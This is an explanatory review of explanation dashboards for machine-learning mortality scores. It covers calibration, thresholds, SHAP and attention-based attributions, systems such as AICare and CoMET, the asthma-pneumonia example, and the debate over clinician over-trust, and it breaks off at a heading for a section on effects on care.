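# Explanation dashboards for machine-learning mortality scores: do they change medical decisions or cause over-trust?

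## What is a mortality risk dashboard, and which decisions is it meant to inform?

A mortality risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will die within a stated period, such as a day, a month or a year. A mortality risk dashboard is a screen that shows one patient's score with supporting information, usually a graph of the patient's scores over time (the risk trajectory) and a list of the measurements that contributed most to the latest score. Clinicians can explore some dashboards by clicking and hovering, while others are static images.

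Intensive care clinicians have long calculated severity scores by adding up points for problems such as low blood pressure and failing kidneys, using cut-offs chosen by experts (Moorman, 2022, *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*). A machine-learning model instead derives its weights from the records of past patients. It can use hundreds of inputs and update its estimate whenever a new result arrives, but nobody can redo the calculation by hand. Dashboard explanations are meant to restore some of clinicians' ability to check the score. It is disputed whether they do this or mostly make the score easier to accept.

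### How a model learns to predict death

Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, followed typical steps to build a small model for a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. They took records of patients treated in the unit in 2015 and 2016, covering age, diagnoses, vital signs, pupil reactions, laboratory results and ventilator use, and turned them into 422 features, or inputs to the model. They divided the numerical features into bands and added a band for "missing" so that the model could also use the absence of a test. They labelled each hospital stay by whether the child died or survived. For the children who died, they used only data from at least 24 hours before death, because a prediction made at the time of death is of no use.

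The team then used a learning algorithm to find patterns associated with death in the 2015 stays, and tested the result on the 2016 stays. The best-performing model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees (here 100). Each tree is a branching series of questions about the features.

This way of training the model has weaknesses. The survivors' data ran up to discharge, so part of the model's task was to distinguish a child one day from death from a child about to go home, which is easier than the question a doctor usually faces. Hospital records also reflect what doctors were already thinking. A blood culture result, for example, exists because somebody ordered the test. Moorman cites work by Beaulieu-Jones and coworkers, who found that much of the predictive power of electronic records lay in the orders that physicians placed on the day of admission. To that extent,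 the model's score reflects the doctor's own concern, and she may mistake it for independent confirmation.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

Barda and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged. A patient at 60% would then appear at 0.6%, still at the top of the list, and a doctor who believed the number might send her home.

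Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed death rates. If a score is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 30% will die. Calibration matters less for a list that sorts the patients on a ward, since the list mainly has to put them in the right order. A dashboard that shows "42%" beside one name needs to be well calibrated, because the clinician sees no ranking and will tend to accept the figure as accurate.

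A threshold is the score at which clinicians are supposed to act. Setting it is a medical judgment about the harms of false alarms and missed cases, and Van Calster and colleagues object to the habit of picking whichever value maximizes a statistical index. Acting at a threshold *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms for each correct one, which is nine at 10% and one and a half at 40%. In Van Calster and colleagues' example of surgery for ovarian tumors, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. Clinicians probably disagree even more about thresholds for mortality scores, because having a conversation too early does much less harm than using an intensive care bed that somebody else needed. A threshold also makes it possible to calculate the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted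 outcome.

These figures are not enough to decide whether a hospital should use a model, because finding out whether it aids decisions requires looking at the decisions themselves. Van Calster and colleagues say that no AUROC value makes a model "useful", and that good ranking and good calibration together are not enough to show that it aids decisions.

### The decisions

What a clinician can do with a probability of death depends mostly on the time it covers.

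In cancer care, the score typically estimates the risk of death over the next several months. It is meant to help the oncologist decide whether to begin advance care planning, in which patient and clinician discuss and record the patient's wishes for future and end-of-life care. The score can be useful even when death cannot be prevented, because a patient who would rather spend her last weeks at home benefits from saying so in time.

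Dialysis follow-up has a similar horizon. Kidney specialists see the same patients for years, and a one-year score could help them choose whom to see sooner, whose nutrition or infections need attention, and with whom to discuss prognosis. Moorman objects that death from any cause within the following year has "no clinical urgency", and he would rather predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, where early treatment helps. He is surely right when the aim is rescue, but a one-year horizon makes conversations about planning possible. His objection does apply to a one-year score that isn't tied to a particular action, because the clinician can agree with it and carry on as before.

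Emergency doctors have only hours to decide who needs a bed, how closely to watch each patient, and who can go home. Heart failure is a well-developed example. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, a 2026 review, describes the COACH trial, which enrolled 5,452 patients with acute heart failure at ten Canadian hospitals. The hospitals used a risk score to guide the choice between admission and discharge, and they arranged rapid outpatient follow-up for the patients who went home. The score's intended use is much clearer here than it is for a one-year dialysis score.

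On general wards, the estimate changes by the hour, and nurses make many of the decisions, such as whom to check next and whether to call a doctor. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another review from 2026, covers a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a system that sends alerts about deteriorating patients. Charge nurses and bedside nurses used its risk information to monitor and assign patients.

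In intensive care, the decision is whether to examine and treat a patient now or wait until the next round. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a system at the University Hospital of Bern that analyzes bedside and laboratory data and issues alerts for impending circulatory or respiratory failure. Researchers there embedded it in a randomized trial whose outcomes included 28-day mortality.

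Intensive care doctors must decide when to discharge each patient. A patient who leaves too early may come back sicker, while one who stays too long risks a hospital infection and occupies a scarce bed. According to ICT&Health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026), a group of Dutch hospitals has introduced Pacmed Critical, software that estimates the risk of readmission or unexpected death within seven days of discharge. Researchers in Leiden have built a model that sorts patients into five risk profiles. Patients in one profile, whose white blood cell count rises substantially in the last 24 hours before planned discharge, were more than three times as likely as the average patient to return. No hospital uses the Leiden model yet.

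Several of these systems predict outcomes broader than death, such as organ failure, emergency transfer or readmission. Their results are indirect evidence about mortality scores, even though the tools are closely related. A finding about a twelve-hour sepsis warning, for example, may not apply to a one-year mortality estimate that requires no immediate action.

### AICare, a dashboard for dialysis patients

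*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes AICare, a web-based dashboard installed in Chinese hospitals. The researchers developed it over six years with senior kidney specialists and obstetricians. The obstetric version predicts preterm birth. At every visit, the kidney version estimates the risk that a patient on peritoneal dialysis (which uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter) will die within one year.

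In early interviews, the clinicians rejected models that gave a single static score because such a score lacked the "narrative context" of the disease. A doctor who sees only a score of 40% cannot tell whether the patient has been at 40% for two years or has climbed from 15% since the spring, and she would handle those two patients differently. The team dropped the simpler networks and tree-based models it had been considering and chose a design that takes account of time.

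The training data came from two hospitals, with 1,224 eligible patients at one and 280 at the other. Zhu and colleagues excluded anyone with less than three months on dialysis, a previous kidney transplant, earlier emergency hemodialysis, or cancer. The score therefore has no real basis for dialysis patients with cancer, who may be the people whose prognosis needs discussing. The team labeled each visit 1 if the patient died within 365 days and 0 if not. For survivors, they discarded visits in the final 365 days of follow-up because those visits lacked a full year of later data. They replaced missing laboratory values with the patient's last recorded value, or with the median if there was no earlier value.

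The model processes the history of each laboratory value separately and accounts for the time between measurements. It then combines the histories into one risk estimate using an attention mechanism, a set of weights that it recalculates for each patient and visit. The attention mechanism also provides the importance scores shown on the screen.

How good is it? In ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth in rotation, the AUROC was 0.898. On the ten cases that the team chose for its study with clinicians, the AUROC was 0.643. That looks like a collapse, but ten cases prove very little. The accuracy figures fit three deaths and seven survivors, which makes 21 possible pairs, and 0.643 is what comes out if the model orders 13 pairs correctly and ties on one. Zhu and colleagues had also deliberately included cases that the model got wrong,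 to see how clinicians would react. (Elsewhere they list five deaths among that hospital's ten cases, so one of the two descriptions must be off.)

Calibration is the shakier part. To stop the model from ignoring the less common outcome, the team duplicated records from the smaller group during training. This teaches a model that death is more common than it is. Afterwards the team applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw output *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability:

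*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

When *z* is 0, the probability is 50% for any *T*. Temperature scaling can therefore move estimates toward or away from 50%, but it cannot lower them all. Suppose 27% of training records end in death and duplication raises the share to half. A patient whose true risk is the average 27% will then tend to get an estimate near 50%, and temperature scaling will leave it there. This matters to doctors who read the percentage as the patient's actual risk, but the size of the effect in AICare is unknown because Zhu and colleagues report only ranking and classification performance.

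The choice of threshold has a related weakness. The team tried 200 values and kept the one with the best F-beta score, a weighted combination of positive predictive value and sensitivity (the share of deaths that the model flags). The team describes this as tuning the threshold to the clinical consequences of each kind of error, but that is true only if the weight is based on those consequences. Van Calster and colleagues ask for this kind of medical argument.

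The screen opens with the risk trajectory, a curve showing the patient's estimated one-year risk of death at each visit. The dashboard overlays the most influential indicators, such as hemoglobin or albumin, on this curve, with larger markers for more important ones. Hovering over a point shows the exact risk and the values of the key features on that date. A doctor who notices that the risk jumped in March can check in a second or two whether albumin fell then.

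A list next to the curve shows all the features at the latest visit, grouped by type of test and sorted by their importance in the model. Each row gives the measured value, its unit and an importance percentage, and clicking a row overlays that feature's history on the risk curve. The list is also searchable, so a clinician can look up the features she considers important even if the model ranked them low.

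Another panel shows a short text written by DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model. The text names the key features, describes the risk and offers advice. Zhu and colleagues prompt the model to write as an experienced clinician and give it the risk percentage, the important features with their weights, and all values from the last visit. They also tell it to leave out concrete numbers. This is an odd choice for a tool promoted for verification, because a doctor cannot easily check prose without figures against the figures beside it. The printed prompt template also includes only one risk value, although the text is supposed to summarize the trajectory.

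A separate view compares the patient with others. The system runs the model on 100 randomly chosen samples and plots any feature's measured value against its importance and against the predicted risk. A clinician can then see whether low albumin regularly goes with high predictions or whether her patient is unusual. She can also check whether the model treats this patient much as it treats similar ones, but she can't tell whether its predictions are right, because the plot doesn't include actual deaths.

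### A bare number and a ward screen

The simplest dashboard shows only a number, with no curve, list, text or comparison. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) describes a test of this form. Clinicians received a file with a patient's data and an electrocardiogram and made yes-or-no predictions about four outcomes. They then saw the same cases with the model's probabilities added and could revise their answers. Clinicians who see only a probability can move toward it or ignore it, but if they disagree with it, they have no explanation to examine.

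CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories), a commercial system in use at the University of Virginia, shows a whole unit at once but gives little explanation of why any patient is at risk. *Incidence of cardiac arrest following implementation of a predictive analytics display* (Spaeder, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in a children's intensive care unit, where large monitors hang at the main work stations. Each bed appears as a comet on a chart. Its horizontal position shows the risk of cardiovascular instability in the next 12 hours, and its vertical position shows the risk of respiratory instability. The tail traces the previous three hours, and a patient in serious danger appears as a large, bright red comet. A list beside the chart ranks the beds by combined risk. This is the square root of the sum of the two squared scores, so scores of 3 and 4 give a combined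 score of 5. Selecting a bed opens a graph of its scores over one, two or three days. The estimates refresh every 15 minutes.

The CoMET scores are multiples of the unit's average risk, which makes them easy to misread. If one patient in 200 becomes unstable in a typical 12-hour window, a score of 4 means a 2% risk. The patient is worth checking, but she will most likely remain stable. An AICare percentage, by contrast, is meant to be the probability itself.

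Both displays show risk as a line over time. Moorman, who helped develop this kind of monitoring, writes that the trend is often a stronger prompt to act than the size of the risk, which agrees with what AICare's clinicians asked for. He adds that clinicians want to know where a rising risk comes from. This evidence is about what clinicians want and notice, and a doctor who prefers a curve to a number may still make the same decisions with either.

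Displays also differ in how staff are expected to respond. A passive display shows a score without requiring or suggesting a response, while an alert is a message shown or sent when a score crosses a threshold. CoMET has been used in more than one way. In the children's unit, the protocol calls for a physician or advanced practice provider to evaluate any patient whose score rises by 2 within three hours or exceeds 4. For an adult cardiology ward, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, planned a looser approach in which a nurse should assess the patient after the same rise and consider calling a doctor, with no action mandated. Clinicians might take a blood culture, start oxygen, call the rapid response team, or look again in an hour. The researchers call this display passive, although it doesn't quite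 fit the strict definition because it came with a suggested response.

### From an accurate score to a patient who benefits

A dashboard can help a patient only if the score is accurate and the clinician sees it, understands it, and changes a decision because of it. The changed decision must then benefit the patient.

Each step can fail on its own. An accurate score may sit on a tab that nobody opens. A nurse may mistake a fourfold risk for an 80% risk. A doctor may understand the score but not change her plan, perhaps because she had already seen that the patient was dying. Or she may start antibiotics six hours sooner in a patient whose illness was not an infection. The losses also compound. If each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the rest, about a third of the patients who could have benefited would do so (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

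In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested CoMET on the cardiology ward across 10,422 hospital visits. Hours free of deterioration did not change.

Different kinds of studies measure different effects of a dashboard. Interviews and questionnaires record what clinicians say about a display, which helps show whether they will look at it and feel they understand it. Vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians decide on written cases instead of real patients, measure effects on decisions, but in a quiet room with nothing at stake. Only studies of real patients can measure effects on patient outcomes. Most research on explanations uses only interviews or vignettes, and most trials with real patients have tested scores with little or no explanation.

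### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is an attitude toward the model, whereas reliance is how far a person's decision follows it. A kidney specialist reports trust when she gives 6 out of 7 to the statement "I am confident in the system", an item on the questionnaire that Zhu and colleagues used. If she puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees the model's 60% and settles on 40%, she has moved half the distance, and researchers would record her reliance as a weight of advice of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices followed incorrect advice even while professing to be skeptical of it, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what people do.

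Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong. For example, the software uses an old albumin value and shows a risk of 8%, so the doctor postpones the next appointment while the patient is wasting away. Under-reliance is rejecting the model when it is right. For example, the score is 70%, but the patient seems cheerful, so the doctor puts off asking about his wishes, and the patient dies four months later.

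One patient's death doesn't show that a 20% risk estimate was wrong, because one in five patients with that risk should die. Researchers therefore either plant a known error in the model's output or turn the percentage into a yes-or-no prediction and compare it with what happened. Zhu and colleagues turned the clinicians' own assessments into yes-or-no predictions, counting anything above 50% as a prediction of death, so an estimate of 45% for a patient who died would count as a mistake.

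Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead a clinician to act on wrong advice or to miss what the system did not flag. For example, a nurse might skip the patient at the bottom of the ranked list, who is bleeding internally but whose monitor readings still look normal. An explanation might plausibly reduce this form of over-reliance by giving the clinician something to check. But explanations might also cause another form of over-reliance, in which a doctor reads the feature list carefully, finds that every item makes medical sense, and follows a wrong prediction as a result.

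## How are the highlighted features computed, and what can a clinician infer from them?

Some dashboards, like AICare, choose which features to highlight using weights that the model uses internally. Others run a second calculation on the finished model. The best-known such calculation is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). A SHAP value is a feature attribution, a number for how much one input contributed to one patient's prediction. A patient's SHAP values together account for the difference between her predicted risk and a baseline, usually the model's average prediction for a reference group.

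Dividing the gap among the inputs is difficult because the effect of one input can depend on the others. Low albumin may add little to the predicted risk of an otherwise healthy patient but a lot to that of a patient who is also old and in shock. SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among partners. The partners join one at a time, and each gets credit for the increase in the total when they join. Each partner's share is the average of that credit over every possible joining order.

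### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical intensive care model has three inputs: albumin (a blood protein that falls with inflammation and poor nutrition), age, and lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen). For an 81-year-old patient with low albumin and high lactate, the model predicts a 46% risk of death. Its average prediction is 10%, so the three inputs together must account for the difference of 36 percentage points.

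The calculation needs the model's prediction when it has only some of the inputs. Most models cannot run with blanks, so the software fills each gap with values from other patients and averages the results. Suppose it gets these figures:

| Inputs the model has | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Albumin | 16% |
| Age | 13% |
| Lactate | 22% |
| Albumin and age | 23% |
| Albumin and lactate | 34% |
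| Age and lactate | 27% |
| All three | 46% |

Three inputs can be added in six orders. In the first row below, adding albumin raises the predicted risk from 10% to 16%, adding age raises it to 23%, and adding lactate raises it to 46%.

| Order of arrival | Albumin adds | Age adds | Lactate adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin, age, lactate | 6 | 7 | 23 |
| Albumin, lactate, age | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Age, albumin, lactate | 10 | 3 | 23 |
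| Age, lactate, albumin | 19 | 3 | 14 |
| Lactate, albumin, age | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Lactate, age, albumin | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| **Average** | **12** | **7** | **17** |

The SHAP values are the averages in the last row, and they add up to the prediction: 10 + 12 + 7 + 17 = 46.

The general formula does the same thing without listing the orders. For an input *i* out of *n* inputs,

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

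Here *S* is a set of inputs that does not include *i*, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the model has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the inputs in *S*, and no others, come before *i*. The second is the change in the average prediction when *i* is added to *S*. The sum runs over every possible *S*. For albumin this gives ⅓ × 6 + ⅙ × 10 + ⅙ × 12 + ⅓ × 19 = 12.

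Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive method with three properties. The contributions sum to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing input gets zero (missingness), and an input's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination (consistency). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives a full proof. The theorem covers how to calculate the contributions once there is a prediction for every combination of inputs. It does not specify how to fill in a missing input, and that choice can change the contributions considerably.

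The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. The Pittsburgh children's model that Barda and colleagues explained with Shapley values used 146 features, which makes about 9 × 10⁴³ sets. Software for models of this size has to sample the sets or take shortcuts, so the values shown on a dashboard are usually estimates.

### Percentage points or log-odds

The example used percentage points, but many tools compute attributions in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, but the resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability. A table in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) shows that adding 1 raises one patient's risk from 0.7% to 1.8% and another's from 50% to 73%. A clinician who reads "lactate +1.0" without a unit could be wrong by a factor of twenty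 about how much lactate changed the risk. A dashboard should therefore print the unit and the baseline beside the list.

### Attributions over time

A risk trajectory also raises the question of when each measurement mattered. Na Pattalung, Ingviya and Chaichulee (2021), in *Feature Explanations in Recurrent Neural Networks for Predicting Risk of Mortality*, computed SHAP values for intensive care patients in three public American databases. Their recurrent neural network reads measurements in time order and carries a running summary from one step to the next. It takes seven vital signs in hourly steps and sixteen laboratory values in eight-hour steps. Over 48 hours that makes 7 × 48 + 16 × 6 = 432 inputs, each of which can have its own SHAP value. The best version reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.91.

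For one patient who died, the network gave a 0.86 probability of death. The display colors measurements that raised the estimate red and those that lowered it blue. Because the network's last layer outputs a probability, attributions to that output are in probability units. Bilirubin, urea nitrogen, clotting time and white cell count had risen forty hours before death, and glucose sixteen hours before. In the last four hours, heart rate rose while oxygen saturation and blood pressure fell.

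The grid looks more precise than it is. When a measurement was missing, the researchers carried the last one forward, so a red square at 4 a.m. may reflect blood drawn the previous evening. They coded a test that nobody had ordered as −1, so an attribution to "albumin" can reflect the absence of an albumin test. Na Pattalung and colleagues also note that SHAP's approximation for deep networks assumes independent inputs and a linear model. But a patient's successive heart rates are not independent, and people build recurrent networks because the relationships aren't linear.

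The 0.86 may be too high, because the team, like AICare's, duplicated records from the smaller group, here the patients who died. They made up about half of each training batch but only 8% to 16% of the databases. SHAP divides the model's output among the features, whether or not that output is too high.

A feature's average importance across many patients is a poor guide to its importance for one patient. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, ranked near the bottom for the databases as a whole, but a large rise in creatinine stood out in the explanation for another patient who died.

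### How attention weights differ

AICare's importance percentages come from its attention weights, not from SHAP values. These weights set how heavily the network counts the list of numbers that represents each laboratory value internally. Zhu and colleagues describe the importance as a feature's contribution to the prediction, scaled from 0 to 1.

A weight of this kind has no plus or minus sign, so a doctor can't tell from a high percentage for albumin whether albumin raised or lowered the risk. The percentages also don't add up to the gap between the patient's risk and a baseline. A weight measures only how strongly the network amplifies a signal, and the effect also depends on the signal itself, so a feature with a smaller weight can have a larger effect. In a simplified case with one number per signal, a weight of 0.6 on a signal of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a signal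 of 2 contributes 0.4.

Researchers have argued about attention weights since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They tested language models, comparing each word's attention weight with how sensitive the output was to small changes in the word and how much the output changed when they deleted it. The agreement was weak in recurrent networks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and often got nearly the same output. If quite different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights are a doubtful explanation of why the model made it.

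A reply titled "Attention is not not Explanation" objected that the substituted weights were artificial. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the reply found that these weights performed less reliably than those the model had learned. This weakens the substitution test but not the finding that attention agrees poorly with other measures. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) found a problem that doesn't depend on artificial weights. The researchers planted known patterns in text, trained models that were over 97% accurate, and then repeated the training ten more times. In some runs attention focused on the articles ("a", "the") that carried the pattern, but in others it also went to articles that had nothing to do with the answer.

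These results transfer to AICare only in part. A recurrent language model mixes information from neighboring words before it applies attention, so the weight on one word partly reflects the others. AICare processes each laboratory value separately at first, which should keep the signals more distinct, although later layers let them influence one another. A hospital could test the percentages by withholding one laboratory value at a time and checking whether the predicted risk changes most for those with the largest weights.

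### Several correct answers for one patient

Even that test has a limitation. In the worked example, withholding albumin from the full set lowers the risk by 19 points, from 46% to 27%. Giving the model albumin alone raises the risk by 6 points, and the SHAP value is 12. All three figures are correct for the same model and patient, but they measure different things. A doctor who reads "albumin: 12 points" as "with average albumin her score would be 34%" has misunderstood the model, regardless of any medical question.

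Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what the model computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that this requirement is incomplete because each test of faithfulness assumes a particular interpretation of what the explanation means. Whoever picks a test has to justify it for the intended use. For a bedside display, the useful interpretation is probably what the score would be if a given value were different, which a clinician could check by changing the value and rerunning the model.

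SHAP values also depend on the baseline, which is the average prediction for a reference group of patients. For a linear model with independent inputs, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If predicted risk rises with age, a 70-year-old's age gets a positive value when the reference patients average 60 and a negative value when they average 80. In *Translating Machine Learning Interpretability into Clinical Insights for ICU Mortality Prediction*, Liao and Aagaard (2025) used two versions of one American database. The death rate was 5.6% in the version with estimates filled in for missing values and 23.7% among patients with complete records. If the average prediction matches the death rate, the attributions for a patient with a predicted risk of 15% total about +9 percentage points against the first baseline and −9 against the second. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*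 (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, also warns that some versions are sensitive to arbitrary baselines.

A subtler difficulty is that when inputs are correlated, the credit each one gets depends on how the software fills in missing values. Suppose a model uses only lactate, and predicts 45% for the fifth of patients with high lactate and 5% for everyone else. The average prediction is 13%, so the prediction for a patient with high lactate is 32 points above average. Suppose also that exactly the same patients have blood that is too acidic (low pH). If the software fills in a missing lactate value from all patients, lactate gets all 32 points and pH gets none. If it uses only patients with a similar pH, pH is as informative as lactate, and each gets 16 points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls these the interventional and observational variants.

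Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the observational approach, but their faster approximations assume independent inputs, which produces interventional values. The interventional variant never assigns importance to a feature the model doesn't use, but it runs the model on impossible patients, such as one with very high lactate and completely normal blood chemistry, for whom the model's output may mean little. The observational variant avoids such patients but can highlight a measurement that the model never used.

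Different models can also reach similar accuracy for different reasons, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. One model might rely on albumin and another on weight loss, yet both might rank patients equally well because frail patients tend to have both low albumin and weight loss. Liao and Aagaard describe the effect as a barrier to clinical use. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on about 131,000 intensive care admissions and got AUROCs of 0.912 and 0.924. Lactate, arterial pH and body temperature were important in both models and under several explanation methods, so the important features don't depend entirely on the choice of model. A feature that is important across models deserves more attention than one that appears in a single list. A dashboard normally shows the list from only one model, so the doctor can't tell which features would also be important in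 another.

The order of the listed features can also change between hospitals. In Na Pattalung and colleagues' study, respiratory rate was the strongest vital sign in the multi-hospital database but second to last in the two databases from a single Boston hospital. The patients differed, and so did the recording method. Nurses checked the rate hourly in Boston, while bedside monitors supplied it automatically elsewhere.

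### The model's reasons and the patient's illness

Na Pattalung and colleagues write that their method gives a "causal explanation" of the network's decisions. That is defensible if it means the causes of the network's output, but the method does not reveal the causes of the patient's decline. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but concede that an attribution can be read causally only if the model itself is causal. Ordinary mortality models are not causal, since they learn which measurements are associated with death.

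Correcting a highlighted value therefore may not help the patient, and some values, such as age, can't be corrected. An albumin infusion would raise a patient's albumin and probably lower her mortality score, but if her albumin is low because of an infection, she still has the infection. A treatment trial would be needed to show whether the infusion lengthens her life. Similarly, if her lactate is high because of shock, treating the shock could save her, but a drug that only cleared lactate from her blood might improve her score without helping her.

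A highlighted value can still prompt a useful check. For example, lactate also rises briefly after a seizure. A doctor who sees that lactate accounts for much of the score, and who knows that the patient had a seizure an hour ago, has good reason to discount the score until the next blood test. She can also notice that a value is out of date or mistyped, or that the inputs leave out something important, such as widespread cancer.

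### Asthma and the pneumonia model

The standard example of a model that relies on a misleading pattern comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana and colleagues describe. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that uses a weighted sum. But a third method, which produced readable rules, had learned the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

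The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that produced the low death rate. The team assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they had no way to know what else needed correcting. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight on asthma.

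Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a model that people can read in full. It adds up the risks shown in a separate graph for each feature and in heat maps for ten pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again appeared to protect patients, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate was meaningless across the normal range, because the database recorded every normal or unmeasured rate as zero.

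This example is good evidence for models that developers can read and edit before anyone uses them, and in this case being readable did not make the model less accurate. It is weaker evidence against SHAP, since a plot of SHAP values for all the asthmatic patients would probably have exposed the pattern in a neural network too. The readable model is clearly easier to repair, because the developer can delete or redraw one graph. Removing asthma from a neural network's inputs might leave the pattern in place through related inputs such as wheezing.

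Spotting the error in the model also took medical knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they could have missed a less familiar error. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, still calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who need to forecast deaths under existing care. It needs repair only when someone uses it to decide what care patients get.

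### The dispute over explaining single predictions

SHAP is a post-hoc explanation, computed afterwards for a model too complex to follow directly. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that such methods are unlikely to deliver what people want from them in decisions about individual patients. They accept that explanations can help developers study a model's general behavior, but argue that a user looking at a single case usually can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. They prefer thorough testing of the model in varied populations.

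In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues similarly caution regulators against requiring explanations of black-box models, out of worry that a plausible story will replace the actual reasons. Some evidence supports this concern. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring acknowledge a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models.

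The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and wants interpretable models in place of explained ones. She argues that an explanation that matched a complex model completely would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. SHAP values sum exactly to the prediction for one patient, but countless models could give this patient 46% with contributions of 12, 7 and 17 and still disagree about another patient. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

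Rudin's position is strong where a simple model is as accurate as a complex one, as with pneumonia, but it gets harder to apply as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built a readable model of hospital readmission that almost exactly matched the best black box (0.7833 against 0.7835), but it has more than 4,000 terms. A doctor can look at the six largest terms for her patient, though she can't read the whole model. Those six terms look much like a SHAP display, although each is an exact part of the model.

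Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without copying a model's workings. Scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons don't match how they reached their judgment. Hatherley and colleagues instead judge an explanation by whether it lets the user predict how the output would change with the inputs. This standard is sensible, but a bare SHAP list doesn't meet it very well. A doctor who sees 12 points for albumin can't tell from that what the score would be with normal albumin. A control that let her change the value and see the new score would do better. The comparison with colleagues is also a little generous, since a colleague can answer a follow-up question.

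Cinà and colleagues answer Ghassemi's point about single cases by distinguishing types of data. A highlighted patch of an X-ray is ambiguous because the viewer can't know whether the model responded to the kidney visible there or to something else. Glucose and body mass index have plain meanings, so a clinician can judge whether it makes sense for them to matter. This distinction favors mortality dashboards over image tools, but their labels can also be unclear, since "albumin" can stand for an old result or for a test that nobody ordered. A sensible reason is also weak evidence that a prediction is correct, because low albumin and high lactate are reasonable grounds for concern both in patients who die and in patients who recover.

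The two sides disagree less about testing than their titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace trials, and they advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible. Because trials are slow and expensive, they also say developers should first use explanations to discard clinically implausible models. The pneumonia project supports this use of explanations. It offers much less support for showing a busy doctor the attributions for a single patient, because the people who caught the asthma error were examining the whole model and had time to ask why a dangerous disease appeared to protect patients.

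## Does showing clinicians a mortality score or risk trajectory change care?

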